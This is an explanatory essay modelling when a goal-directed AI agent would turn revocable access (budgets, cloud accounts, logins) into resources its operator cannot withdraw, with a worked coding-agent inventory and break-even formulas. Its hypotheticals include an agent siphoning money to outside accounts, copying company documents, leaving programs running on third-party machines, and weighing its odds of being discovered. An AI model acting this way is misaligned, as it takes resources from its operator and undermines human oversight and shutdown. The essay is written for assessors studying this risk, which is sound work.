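# Why goal-directed agents might turn revocable access into resources that cannot be withdrawn

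## Revocable access and the case for expecting agents to want resources

An AI agent is a computer program that is given an objective, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan, adjusting as results come in. Many agents have a large language model at their core. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a setup in which a person states the objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and a surrounding system executes the steps and feeds the results back. Almost everything such an agent uses belongs to someone else, so its access is revocable, meaning that another party can decide to end it.

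A coding agent that maintains a company's billing software might have a cloud account for running tests, a budget of $2,000 a month for computing and outside services, a login to the company's code and internal chat, and access to the language model that does its planning. The company, as the agent's operator, can end all four in an afternoon. The tests then stop, the company keeps the unspent money, the login fails, and the agent can no longer use the model. But the code it has already delivered keeps running, its messages stay in other people's inboxes, and a supplier it paid in advance may still owe the service. If the agent had also sent money to an outside account, copied files to a machine elsewhere, or bought hardware, some of that would stay usable too, by any person or system left to use it.

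An irrevocable resource is one that an agent can still use after the party that granted access withdraws it. Irrevocability is a matter of degree, since courts can freeze accounts and hardware wears out. Conversion is the use of revocable access to obtain an irrevocable resource. This section asks whether a goal-directed agent would prefer irrevocable resources, and how much of its ability to act could come to depend on them. The first question builds on older literature about why agents with very different goals would want some of the same things.

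### Goals, expected utility and discounting

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. If the coding agent's final goal is billing software that works, computing time is an instrumental goal. An agent "wants" something, in this sense, if it picks actions that it expects to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings. Its final goals need not be ones that people would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

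Economists describe choice under uncertainty with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Suppose the coding agent can either patch a fault or rewrite the whole module. The patch has a 90 percent chance of a result worth 10, the rewrite has a 50 percent chance of a result worth 15, and failure is worth 0 in both cases. The patch has an expected utility of 9 and the rewrite 7.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the patch.

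In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. An AI able to inspect and modify itself would have reason to remove such faults, and Omohundro holds that an agent with none left behaves as an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney uses the same model of choice but calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments like Omohundro's for it. For an agent built on a language model, expected utility maximisation is best treated as an approximation whose accuracy needs to be checked.

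An agent discounts when it gives less weight to later results. If each month of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, a result a year away counts for about 28 percent as much as one today. If each month halves the weight, it counts for 1/4,096 as much. The same arithmetic applies to the risk of losing a resource. If an operator has a one in ten chance of shutting off a server each month, the server has about a 28 percent chance of still being available in a year. But discounting reduces the future value of everything the agent holds, while the risk of withdrawal reduces only the value of resources that someone can withdraw.

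### Why agents would want to survive and to gather resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) shaped how the subject is discussed. Its best-known example is a chess robot whose utility function counts games of chess and contains nothing about survival. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so any action that prevents this has higher expected utility, and the robot will take such actions if it can. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional about chess and being turned off, and reports that a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

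A similar argument applies to resources. Computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and energy, so an agent with more of these can do better at almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies this to the chess robot, which needs computing power to search for moves and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The robot would also prefer to get these resources early, so that it can use them for longer.

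Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and defines them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge of the kind people sometimes resist by willpower. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because failing to would interfere with those aims. An agent can likewise convert access into a resource it owns without wanting to own things for their own sake, as long as it expects owning that resource to help it achieve its goals.

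Bostrom's version of the argument concerns an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, such an agent could make success more likely by being around to act, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. One objection to extending this reasoning to resources is that people accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, so an AI with no social rivals might stop at a modest level. Bostrom replies that the value of resources depends on what the holder can do with them, and that an agent with advanced technology would rarely run out of uses, which include faster computation, longer running time, backup systems and defences. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

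Survival and resources are among the things Bostrom calls convergent instrumental values. By his definition, an instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that such values exist, so that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026) disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Several researchers have tried to formalize the thesis as theorems about power.

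These arguments show that agents have an incentive to acquire resources, other things being equal, but they show much less about how strong it is. Bostrom acknowledges that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful, may often find that getting more isn't worth using what they have. A coding agent on a monthly budget is closer to that description than to the space-colonising intelligence in Bostrom's main example.

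### Which resources, when someone can take some of them back

If the older argument is right, the coding agent will want computing power. It could get this as hours on the company's cloud account or as a machine that nobody can reclaim. Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons why the agent would want more computing power, but no explicit rule for choosing between these two forms.

Omohundro explicitly extends the unplugging argument to "loss of its resources", and predicts that systems will store their data redundantly and in several places. But he is concerned with protecting what an agent already has from damage, intruders and theft. He does not consider how an agent would choose between rented and owned resources, or ask how much usefulness it would give up to move from renting to owning. In Bostrom's strongest case, the distinction between the two disappears. The agent is a singleton, an intelligence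 so far ahead that it faces no significant rivals or opposition, so no one else could withdraw its resources.

An agent that does face an operator could respond to the risk of losing access in several ways. It could try to stop the operator from withdrawing access, as the chess robot does. It could rush to finish the work while the access lasts. Or it could convert the access into resources the operator cannot withdraw, which leaves the operator free to end the access but reduces what the agent would lose. An agent that cannot resist shutdown, or is firmly averse to resisting it, might still have a reason to convert, so evidence that an agent accepts being switched off is not enough to predict how it will treat its budget.

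The value of a resource to an agent depends on what the agent can do with it while it remains usable. A resource that nobody can withdraw has a longer expected useful life than an otherwise identical one that someone might withdraw, so it has higher expected utility.

Suppose the coding agent must choose between two identical servers for the coming year. The owned server is available for all twelve months. The rented one is certain for the first month, but at the end of every month there is a one in ten chance that its owner ends the access permanently. Its expected use is 1 month, plus 0.9 of a month, plus 0.81, and so on through the twelfth term, or about 7.2 months in total. The owned server is therefore worth about 67 percent more. This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent uses the server for, so the preference for the owned server looks like a candidate for a convergent one.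 Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* offers some formal support, finding that even agents with randomly selected desires lean towards choices that leave less up to chance.

The inference applies only to resources that are "otherwise alike", so it doesn't establish whether an agent would accept a much smaller resource because it is safer. The company's cloud account may give the agent a hundred times the computing power that its budget could buy outright. Moving from one to the other also takes money and time, and may reduce the operator's trust.

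### What the inference assumes

Even between equal things the ranking holds only under certain assumptions, and an agent can fail any one of them.

The argument applies only if the agent cares about the future. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation makes the same assumption, and it matters at least as much here, because the owned server is better than the rented one only in the months after access is withdrawn. If the coding agent's goal is to close one fault report by this evening, both servers will last that long and it has no reason to prefer either. Discounting future results weakens the preference for the owned server without removing it. If the agent multiplies the weight of results by 0.9 for each month of delay, the owned server's advantage falls from 67 percent to 48 percent. If it halves the weight each month, the advantage falls to 10 percent.

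Bostrom mentions a very high discount rate as one reason an agent might not invest in new technology. But Bostrom also shows that steady discounting need not ever stop an agent from acquiring resources, since the resources spent on a far-future expedition are discounted by the same factor as those it would bring in. Discounting discourages acquisition when a long wait separates the spending from the benefit. Conversion often involves such a wait, because the agent spends resources now and gains only if and when someone withdraws its access. A narrow goal is also a less reliable sign of a short horizon than it looks, as the 32-paperclip example suggests. An agent that keeps verifying finished work still has a use for next month's server, though it would pay for that server only if one more check were worth the price.

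The agent also has to expect that it may lose access while the resource is still useful to it. Its incentive depends on this expectation, whatever the operator intends. An agent that has never considered losing its account has no reason to prepare for the loss, even if the company plans to close the account on Friday, while an agent that wrongly expects closure has the full incentive to prepare. An agent that wants only to finish a job loses nothing it needs if the company reliably closes the account only after the job is done.

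Finally, the agent must still be able to benefit after its access is withdrawn. This is the hardest assumption for the coding agent to meet, because the operator can also shut down the language model. If the operator withdraws the login, account, budget and model together, money in an outside account is useless unless someone or something else can spend it. "Benefit" must therefore mean that the agent's goals advance, since the agent may no longer exist. The assumption could then hold in several ways. The operator may withdraw only part of the access and leave the model running. Another copy may also carry on. Bostrom notes that software agents which can duplicate themselves need not care much about the survival of any particular copy, so long as something with the same goals continues. Omohundro adds that a system may create proxies, which are agents that promote its goals, but expects the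 system to be surer of its own commitment to those goals than of anyone else's. A resource held by a proxy would therefore be worth somewhat less to it.

Some goals can be achieved without the agent still running. If the coding agent wants the billing software to stay online, five years of prepaid hosting serves that goal even if every copy of the model is switched off. But if it wants the software to keep improving, the same hosting does almost nothing once the model has stopped.

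## Sorting an agent's holdings by what survives withdrawal

The value of a resource after withdrawal depends on both the resource and the agent's goal, so someone assessing an agent has to go through its holdings one at a time. A holding here is anything the agent can use, on whatever terms.

### Making the list

An agent works with much more than accounts and budgets. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the resources of tool-using agents into six categories: computing infrastructure; credentials and permissions; quotas, time and budgets; identity and reputation; information; and channels for communication and coordination. The coding agent's reputation is one such resource. If engineers approve its changes with little checking, that helps it get work done, just as a server does.

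One holding can also bring others with it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task authorized to spend twenty dollars on one read-only computing instance. The price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential that can affect outside networks. In another example, four aliases each enrol a free worker, and the budget shows no change. These are hypothetical cases that Zhu and Wang constructed to make a point about access control, but they are still a good reason to record what each holding lets the agent do as well as what it cost.

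The assessor then asks the same questions of every item:

- Who can end the agent's use of it?
- How fast can they do so?
- Does anything useful remain? Residual usefulness, q, is the fraction of its usefulness to the agent's goals that a resource keeps after the operator withdraws access.
- How quickly does the remainder lose value? The decay rate, d, is the fraction of its usefulness that the resource loses each period through ageing, seizure or obsolescence.
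- Can the agent exchange it for other things?

A resource with a q of 0.8 and a d of 0.2 a year keeps 80 percent of its usefulness immediately after withdrawal and 64 percent a year later. Both q and d help determine whether conversion is worthwhile for the agent. They also depend on the agent's goal, so the assessor has to settle on a goal before scoring any resource.

### Who can end the use, and how fast

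An employer cannot simply take back money that has reached an outside bank account, but the bank can freeze it, and a court can order the bank to do so. Whether a holding is revocable therefore depends on who is trying to revoke it. Calling the money irrevocable means only that the party that granted the access cannot take it back on its own.

Digital money is similar. Whoever holds the keys to a cryptographic wallet controls it, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. But if the wallet contains stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, the issuer may be able to freeze them. The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technical means to obey lawful orders, including orders to seize, freeze or destroy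 them. Tether (2026), which issues the stablecoin USD₮, announced in April that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after US authorities shared information about unlawful conduct.

Qu and colleagues observe that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, so the legal owner of a server that an agent "owns" is some person or company. If the agent paid with its employer's money, that owner may well be the employer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, discusses companies that AI systems control, which it calls A-corps. An A-corp could hold money and contracts in its own name, and anyone with legal power over the company would have some power over what the agent can use.

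Anything the operator takes back at withdrawal lowers q, and a later freeze by a bank or court counts towards d. The two are linked in practice, because an employer that finds money missing will probably go to court soon. The risk of seizure is therefore likely to be highest in the first months, so a constant d is only an approximation.

Even an ordinary login can take a while to end. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, access tokens, which a program presents in place of a password, last one hour by default. An application may also issue its own session token, which Microsoft's login service can't directly revoke, so a user may stay signed in to that application after an administrator has disabled the account. Microsoft is working on cancelling access tokens in near real time. An hour's delay may not matter much when an employee leaves, but in that time software can convert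 its remaining access into resources that can't be withdrawn.

### What is left, and how long it lasts

Almost no one can take back a copied file except whoever controls the machine that stores it. Microsoft notes that administrators can wipe company data from a device only while it is connected to the internet, and that an offline device keeps whatever it has stored. A copied file loses its value mainly by going out of date.

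How fast text loses value depends on its subject. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of Reddit posts and tested how well it predicted the next word in later posts. They then worked out how much fresh text would have given equally good predictions. If 50 megabytes of new text did as well as 100 megabytes of old, the old text had lost half its value. By this measure, posts about world news lost half their value in about 3 years (a d of about 21 percent a year), posts about technology in about 13 years (5 percent), and posts about history in more than 100 years (less than 1 percent).

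The experiment measured how useful data was for predicting conversation, but an agent may want data for a more demanding task. A list of unpaid invoices could be useless within weeks, and a copied password is useless once someone changes it.

The evidence on how quickly hardware loses value conflicts. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that rental rates for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, had fallen about 70 percent from their peak, from over $8 an hour to around $2.50. Demand then recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in which customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, though most observers had expected rents to keep falling. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (August 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100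 chips, launched in 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. The same article mentions a Google architect's 2024 estimate that such chips last one to three years in a data centre, and says that large cloud companies write them off over six years. If the loss of value is spread evenly, d in the first year is about 17 percent for a six-year life and 33 percent for a three-year life.

Part of this disagreement is about prices, which matter to an agent only if it plans to sell or rent out the hardware. A working chip can do as many calculations in its fifth year as in its first, no matter how cheap newer chips have become. So d is lower for an agent that plans to use its server than for one holding it as a store of value.

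### Irrevocable and irreversible

A resource is irrevocable if the grantor cannot take it back, whereas a choice is irreversible if the holder cannot undo it. The two words are easy to confuse because both suggest that something is final.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) calls an investment irreversible when the firm cannot disinvest, so the money is a sunk cost. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the plant loses value and other steel companies have little reason to pay much for it. Computers are useful in almost any industry, but Pindyck notes that even new ones resell for well below their purchase price, which makes buying them partly irreversible.

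Money in an outside account is irrevocable by the employer, but it commits the agent to very little, since the agent can still spend it on anything for sale. A machine built for a single task may be both irrevocable and irreversible, because the employer can't reclaim it and the agent can't turn it back into money. An irreversible purchase can also be revocable. If the agent uses its budget to reserve a year of computing through the company's own cloud account, it may be unable to get a refund, and the company can still close the account next week.

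The distinction affects how much an agent gives up by converting. Pindyck argues that making an irreversible purchase means losing the option to wait for better information. In one of his examples, building a factory today is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year to see whether the price of its product rises is worth $386 in today's money. An agent keeps most of this flexibility if it converts its budget into cash, but loses it if it buys a specialised machine.

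Reversing a payment may not reverse the acquisition. Zhu and Wang describe a refund that restores the money but leaves the purchased credential working. An operator who checks only the financial accounts would think the credential was gone.

### The dependence problem

If an agent's model runs on the operator's servers and the operator shuts it off, the agent's remaining resources may have nobody to use them. This dependence problem limits the value of almost everything discussed so far. *How to Count AIs* treats cutting off an agent's computing power as ending the agent.

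An agent that earns its own money can still be shut down. Qu and colleagues describe a series of levels through which agents might become independent of their operators. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies everything and can halt the agent by revoking its credentials. At the next, the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs on a particular host or through a particular account, and shutting down that host or account can disable it "irrespective of its balance". At the level above that, the agent can restart on other machines, so it no longer depends on a single host.

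How much has to survive depends partly on what one counts as the agent. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on language models. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, can take up a terabyte. The text files are so easy to keep that they are close to irrevocable, but they are useless without a model to act on them, a machine to run on and, eventually, money. The essay identifies hosting companies, model providers and payment services as parties that could cut these off, though it predicts that doing so could be anywhere from simple to very difficult.

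An assessor can handle this by scoring q twice, once assuming that something still runs the agent after withdrawal and once assuming that nothing does.

### Ten holdings of one coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's final goal is for the company's billing software to keep working for the next five years. The company supplies the language model, the cloud account, the budget and the login. Over a year, the agent has delivered code, copied documents to an outside machine, put money in an outside account, bought a server, set up a monitoring program on a third party's machine and prepaid a hosting contract. The company now withdraws everything it supplied. The scores and times in the table are illustrative.

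| Holding | Who can end its use, and how fast | q if the agent still runs | q if it does not | d per year | Exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference | Company or model provider, at once | 0 | 0 | – | Only through the work it does |
| Cloud account | Company or cloud provider, in minutes | 0 | 0 | – | Only through the work it does |
| Unspent budget | Company, at once | 0 | 0 | – | Yes, within spending rules |
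| Login to code and chat | Company, in an hour or so | 0 | 0 | – | No |
| Source code already delivered | Company, whenever it likes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Copy of company documents | Whoever runs the outside machine, in minutes; a court, in months | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | Rarely |
| Money in an outside account | Bank, token issuer or court, in days or weeks | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes, for almost anything |
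| Owned server | Legal owner or whoever houses it, in days; a court, in months | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes, at a loss |
| Monitoring program on a third party's machine | Host, minutes after noticing it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Prepaid five-year hosting contract | Host or company, in weeks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 at first | If the terms allow transfer |

The money and the server become useless if the agent stops, because someone has to decide what to do with them. The code, the monitoring program and the contract stay mostly useful because they work without further decisions. So an agent that expects the company to switch off its model has more reason to buy hosting than to save cash, while one that expects to keep running elsewhere would usually do better with the cash. An operator that can reliably stop every copy of the agent should therefore examine programs and contracts most closely, and an operator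 that can't should start with the money.

The model, the cloud account, the budget and the login score zero, but the agent used them to get everything else in the table. The budget is the easiest to convert into resources that cannot be withdrawn, because money buys so many things.

The delivered code is different because the company could delete it but has good reason to keep it. Its q is 0.8 because the agent did its job, so a high q is not by itself a sign that an agent has been converting access. Its d of 0.2 allows for faults that appear when other systems change and nobody updates the code.

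The copied documents score only 0.4 even if the agent still runs, because without a login it can read about the billing software but can't change it. Their d falls between the rates that Valavi and colleagues found for technology and world news. For the money, d covers inflation and the risk of a freeze. The server's d roughly matches a six-year life, and its q allows for the cost of power and a place to keep it.

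The contract scores slightly lower if the agent has stopped, because the agent can no longer complain when the host performs badly. It also expires on a fixed date, so its d rises from 0.2 in the first year to 0.25 in the second and 1 in the last. The company is probably legally the customer and may be able to cancel.

The monitoring program checks the billing site and emails the company's engineers when the site fails. It might run for years, or it might stop next week if the host notices it, so its d is high. An agent can leave such a program behind without planning to outlast its access. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, reports that agents readily created background processes with no stopping condition when users made routine requests. The inventory should therefore include everything the agent has left running, including programs it started for ordinary tasks.

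## Calculating when conversion pays

Conversion usually means exchanging something large that the company can take away for something smaller that it can't. Whether the agent gains depends on how likely withdrawal is, how much usefulness the exchange loses, how much of the result survives, and how much the agent cares about later months. The break-even model below, an illustration made for this reference, combines these quantities. Its numbers don't describe any real system.

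### The break-even yield

Suppose the coding agent's access helps its goal by the same amount, r, every month. The withdrawal rate, h, is the chance each month that the company ends the access for good. The discount factor, g, is the weight the agent gives to a result one month away. If g is 0.99, the agent values next month's work at 99 percent of this month's.

The agent is sure of its access this month. It counts next month's use at g(1 − h) of the full amount, because it discounts the future by g and has only a 1 − h chance of still having access. The month after that counts at the square of this factor, and so on. The whole series adds up to:

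value of access = r / (1 − g(1 − h))

With a g of 0.99 and no risk of withdrawal, the access is worth 100 months of use. A withdrawal rate of 1 percent a month reduces this to about 50 months, and a rate of 10 percent reduces it to about 9.

Suppose the agent exchanges this access for a permanent substitute. The conversion yield, k, is the substitute's monthly usefulness divided by that of the access the agent gave up. If the agent gives up its cloud account for a server that does 60 percent as much for its goal, k is 0.6. The server's residual usefulness, q, determines how much of the server's monthly usefulness the agent keeps after withdrawal.

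The substitute therefore provides kr a month until withdrawal and qkr a month afterwards. The easiest way to add this up is to split it into a part that lasts forever, worth qkr a month, and a part that ends with the access, worth (1 − q)kr a month:

value of substitute = qkr / (1 − g) + (1 − q)kr / (1 − g(1 − h))

The break-even yield, k*, is the yield at which this equals the value of the access. Solving for it gives:

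k* = 1 / (1 + qgh / (1 − g))

The agent gains by converting if k is higher than k*. This break-even yield does not depend on the amount r, so it is the same for an agent that maintains billing software and one that counts grains of sand, as long as they have the same g, h and q.

| Discount factor g | Withdrawal rate h, per month | Residual usefulness q | Break-even yield k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.91 |
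| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1 | 0.99 |

Even at a modest withdrawal rate of 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent a year, a patient agent would give up almost half the usefulness of its access to make it completely safe from withdrawal. At 10 percent a month, it would give up more than nine tenths.

The dependence problem enters the calculation through q, and the result changes a great deal if the substitute doesn't survive well. Since q and h appear in the formula only as a product, reducing q to a tenth has the same effect as reducing h to a tenth, and either change brings the break-even yield to 0.91. If q is zero, the agent has nothing to gain, because the substitute stops being useful when the access would have.

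Short-sighted agents have little reason to convert their access. The combined weight of all the months after the current one is g/(1 − g), which is 99 when g is 0.99 but only 1 when g is 0.5. An agent with a g of 0.5, which halves the weight of results each month, would therefore give up at most 1 percent of its access to escape a withdrawal rate of 1 percent.

### Substitutes that lose value

The model so far assumes that a converted resource works as well in ten years as it does today. Suppose instead that it has a monthly decay rate of d, and that q is 1. It is then worth kr / (1 − g(1 − d)), and the break-even yield becomes:

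k* = (1 − g(1 − d)) / (1 − g(1 − h))

When d equals h, the break-even yield is 1, because the substitute fades as fast as the access is likely to disappear. When d is higher than h, it is above 1, so the substitute has to start out more useful than the access it replaces. If g is 0.99 and the withdrawal rate is 1 percent a month, the break-even yield is 0.75 at a monthly decay rate of 0.5 percent and 1.50 at 2 percent.

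Most real holdings have both a q below 1 and some decay. The same method then gives:

k* = [1 / (1 − g(1 − h))] / [q / (1 − g(1 − d)) + (1 − q) / (1 − g(1 − d)(1 − h))]

The earlier inventory of the coding agent's holdings gave money in an outside account a q of 0.9 and a d of 0.1 a year, and an owned server a q of 0.8 and a d of 0.2 a year, assuming that the agent still runs. These decay rates come to about 0.9 and 1.8 percent a month. With a g of 0.99, the break-even yields are:

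| Substitute | k* if h is 1% a month | k* if h is 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Money in an outside account | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Owned server | 1.50 | 0.31 |

If the company is unlikely to end the access, saving money is worthwhile only if the agent can exchange the access for nearly its full value, and a server is worthwhile only if it is at least 1.5 times as useful as the access given up. If the company has a 10% chance of ending the access each month, the agent gains from either option, even if it loses much of the access's value in the exchange. Decay rates of this size are easy to overlook, but at the lower withdrawal rate they remove nearly all of the incentive that the first table seemed to show.

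### The risk of losing everything else

An agent that converts part of its access risks losing the rest, because a company that discovers the conversion may immediately withdraw what remains. Suppose the agent converts a share x of its access and, with probability p, the company finds out and withdraws the remaining share.

Call the value of the whole access V. The ratio k/k* shows how much more the substitute is worth than the access it replaced, so the converted share is worth x(k/k*)V. The remaining share is worth (1 − x)V, and the agent keeps it with probability 1 − p. Conversion pays if these add up to more than V, which happens when:

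p < x(k/k* − 1) / (1 − x)

With a conversion yield of 0.6 and a break-even yield of 0.5025 (the exact figure for a withdrawal rate of 1 percent with no decay), the agent gains about 19 percent on whatever it converts. If it converts a tenth of its access, it gains about 2 percent of the total but risks losing the other nine tenths if discovered. Conversion is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 2.2 percent.

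The limit is so low because the exchange was only slightly profitable to begin with. At a withdrawal rate of 10 percent, the same server is worth more than six times the access it replaces. The agent would then gain even with a 62 percent chance of discovery, because it already expects to lose its access and so loses little if caught.

This condition assumes that the company never recovers the converted part. If the company seized it on discovery, the limit in the first example would fall only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent, because the agent had converted so little. For an agent that converts half its access, the limit would fall from 19 to 9 percent. The condition also assumes that q is 1. If q is lower, discovery makes the converted part less useful sooner than withdrawal otherwise would have, so the agent can tolerate less risk.

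The limit rises with x because an agent that converts nearly everything has little left to lose. But larger exchanges are probably easier to notice, which would also raise p, and the model doesn't determine whether p or the limit rises faster.

Access that the agent isn't using is a special case. Suppose that $300 of the coding agent's $2,000 monthly budget is left on the last day of the month and the company is about to reclaim it. The agent would lose the money anyway, so converting it at even a terrible rate is a gain if nobody finds out. However, the $300 is worth at most 15 percent of one month's access, while the access at risk is worth about 50 months, so the agent gains only if the chance of discovery is below roughly 0.3 percent. An agent with secure access and plenty of future work would take leftover money only if it were very confident of avoiding discovery or very careless about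 the odds.

### Spending faster or investing less

Economists have studied a similar problem for owners of mines, oil fields and forests that a government might take. In 1975 Ngo Van Long analysed an owner whose resource might be nationalised at an unknown date. The threat leads the owner to extract faster at first, and the resource runs out sooner unless the government takes it before then. If the chance of nationalisation is constant, the owner behaves as though the interest rate had risen. A government can take oil in the ground much more easily than the profit from oil already sold, so selling early is a form of conversion.

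But extraction often requires investment that the owner could lose too. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (1997) multiply an investor's ordinary discount for time by the chance of still owning the asset, which gives a discount factor of the same form as g(1 − h). They predict that insecure owners will cut down forests, because cutting takes mainly labour and a standing tree is worth less to someone who may not own it later. Oil extraction needs wells, pumps and pipelines. An owner who fears losing an oil field will pump faster with existing equipment but buy less new equipment, so production may end up slower.

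To test this, Bohn and Deacon measured how investment across countries varied with the type of government and with events such as revolutions, purges and guerrilla warfare. They used the results to build an index of ownership risk and compared it with how countries used their forests and oil. Where the risk was higher, forests tended to shrink, and countries tended to explore less for oil and extract it more slowly. The published version, *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Deacon and Bohn, 2000), again reports a significant and sizeable effect on both resources. These comparisons are stronger evidence of the pattern than of ownership risk causing it, because a civil war can also stop drilling for other reasons.

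The coding agent could respond to insecure access in two ways without obtaining anything that outlasts it. One is to spend the budget sooner. If the agent delays a purchase by a month, it may lose the chance to make it, so waiting must improve the result enough to make up for that risk. With a g of 0.99, the improvement must be at least 2 percent at a withdrawal rate of 1 percent, and 12 percent at a rate of 10 percent.

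The agent could also stop making improvements whose benefits arrive slowly. Suppose it can spend 20 hours building a better test system that saves one hour a month, starting next month, for as long as its access lasts. At a withdrawal rate of 1 percent, the savings are worth about 49 hours, so the agent builds it. At 10 percent, they are worth about 8 hours, so the agent doesn't build it, which could look like carelessness to the company.

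A higher risk of losing access makes conversion more attractive, but it can also prevent the agent from finishing. If the agent needs six months of access to set up an outside arrangement, it has a 94 percent chance of finishing when the withdrawal rate is 1 percent a month, but only a 53 percent chance when the rate is 10 percent. A conversion that takes an hour is very unlikely to be interrupted, so a high withdrawal rate favours quick exchanges, such as moving money, over ones that need long preparation.

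### When conversion costs flexibility

In the break-even model, each resource has a fixed usefulness, but agents often don't know what they will need. When they don't, they also have to weigh the flexibility they would lose by making an irreversible purchase.

The economic theory of this loss began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefit. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that someone can develop now or later. Preserving the land now leaves both choices open, but developing it rules out preserving it later. The value of keeping the choice open is the expected result of deciding after learning more, minus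 the expected result of the best decision made today.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example with a forest whose worth is still unknown. Preserving it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. Someone who waits to find out can choose 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, but someone who commits to preservation today may be left with 60.

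The coding agent faces such a choice if the company will decide next month whether to move its billing to a new platform, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A specialised test machine would be worth 30 to the agent's goal if the company moves and 10 if it doesn't. Cloud time bought with the same money would be worth 18 either way. If the agent has to choose today, the machine is better, with an expected value of 20. If it waits, it can buy the machine if the company moves and cloud time if it doesn't, which is worth 24 on average, or 4 more than choosing today.

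But waiting works only if the agent still has the budget next month. Ignoring discounting, if the chance of withdrawal is above one in six, waiting is worth less than 20, so buying the machine now is the better option, provided the company can't reclaim it.

Now suppose the agent can also move the money to an outside account, losing a tenth of its usefulness, and decide next month what to buy. This option is worth nine tenths of 24, or 21.6, whether or not the company withdraws the budget. Leaving the money in the budget is better if the chance of withdrawal is below 10 percent, and moving it is better above that. Buying the machine early is never the best choice when the agent has this option. The value of keeping options open therefore discourages converting the budget into specialised equipment, but it can encourage converting it into cash.

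Waiting has value in these examples only because the agent learns something. Fisher stresses this condition and adds that the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. In the break-even model, the withdrawal rate never changes and the agent learns nothing by waiting, so if converting would be worthwhile next month, it is worthwhile today.

If the company always gave notice before withdrawing access and the agent could still convert after being notified, an agent with a yield below 1 would do best to keep its full access until the notice arrived. Until then, it would appear to have no interest in conversion.

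### Human override as a cost to any goal

In the break-even model, a higher withdrawal rate always makes access less valuable, whatever the agent wants. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends a similar but broader claim about people's power to stop or redirect an AI agent. Clark argues that if a goal takes time to reach and achieving it doesn't in itself require people to exist and do well, the agent can expect to achieve less of it the more likely people are to override the agent. This assumes that people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply, and the damage an intervention does to the goal all stay the same.

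Clark describes the claim as nearly true by definition once all its conditions are met. The model supports this, because the value of access falls as h rises for every positive r, and r can measure usefulness to any goal.

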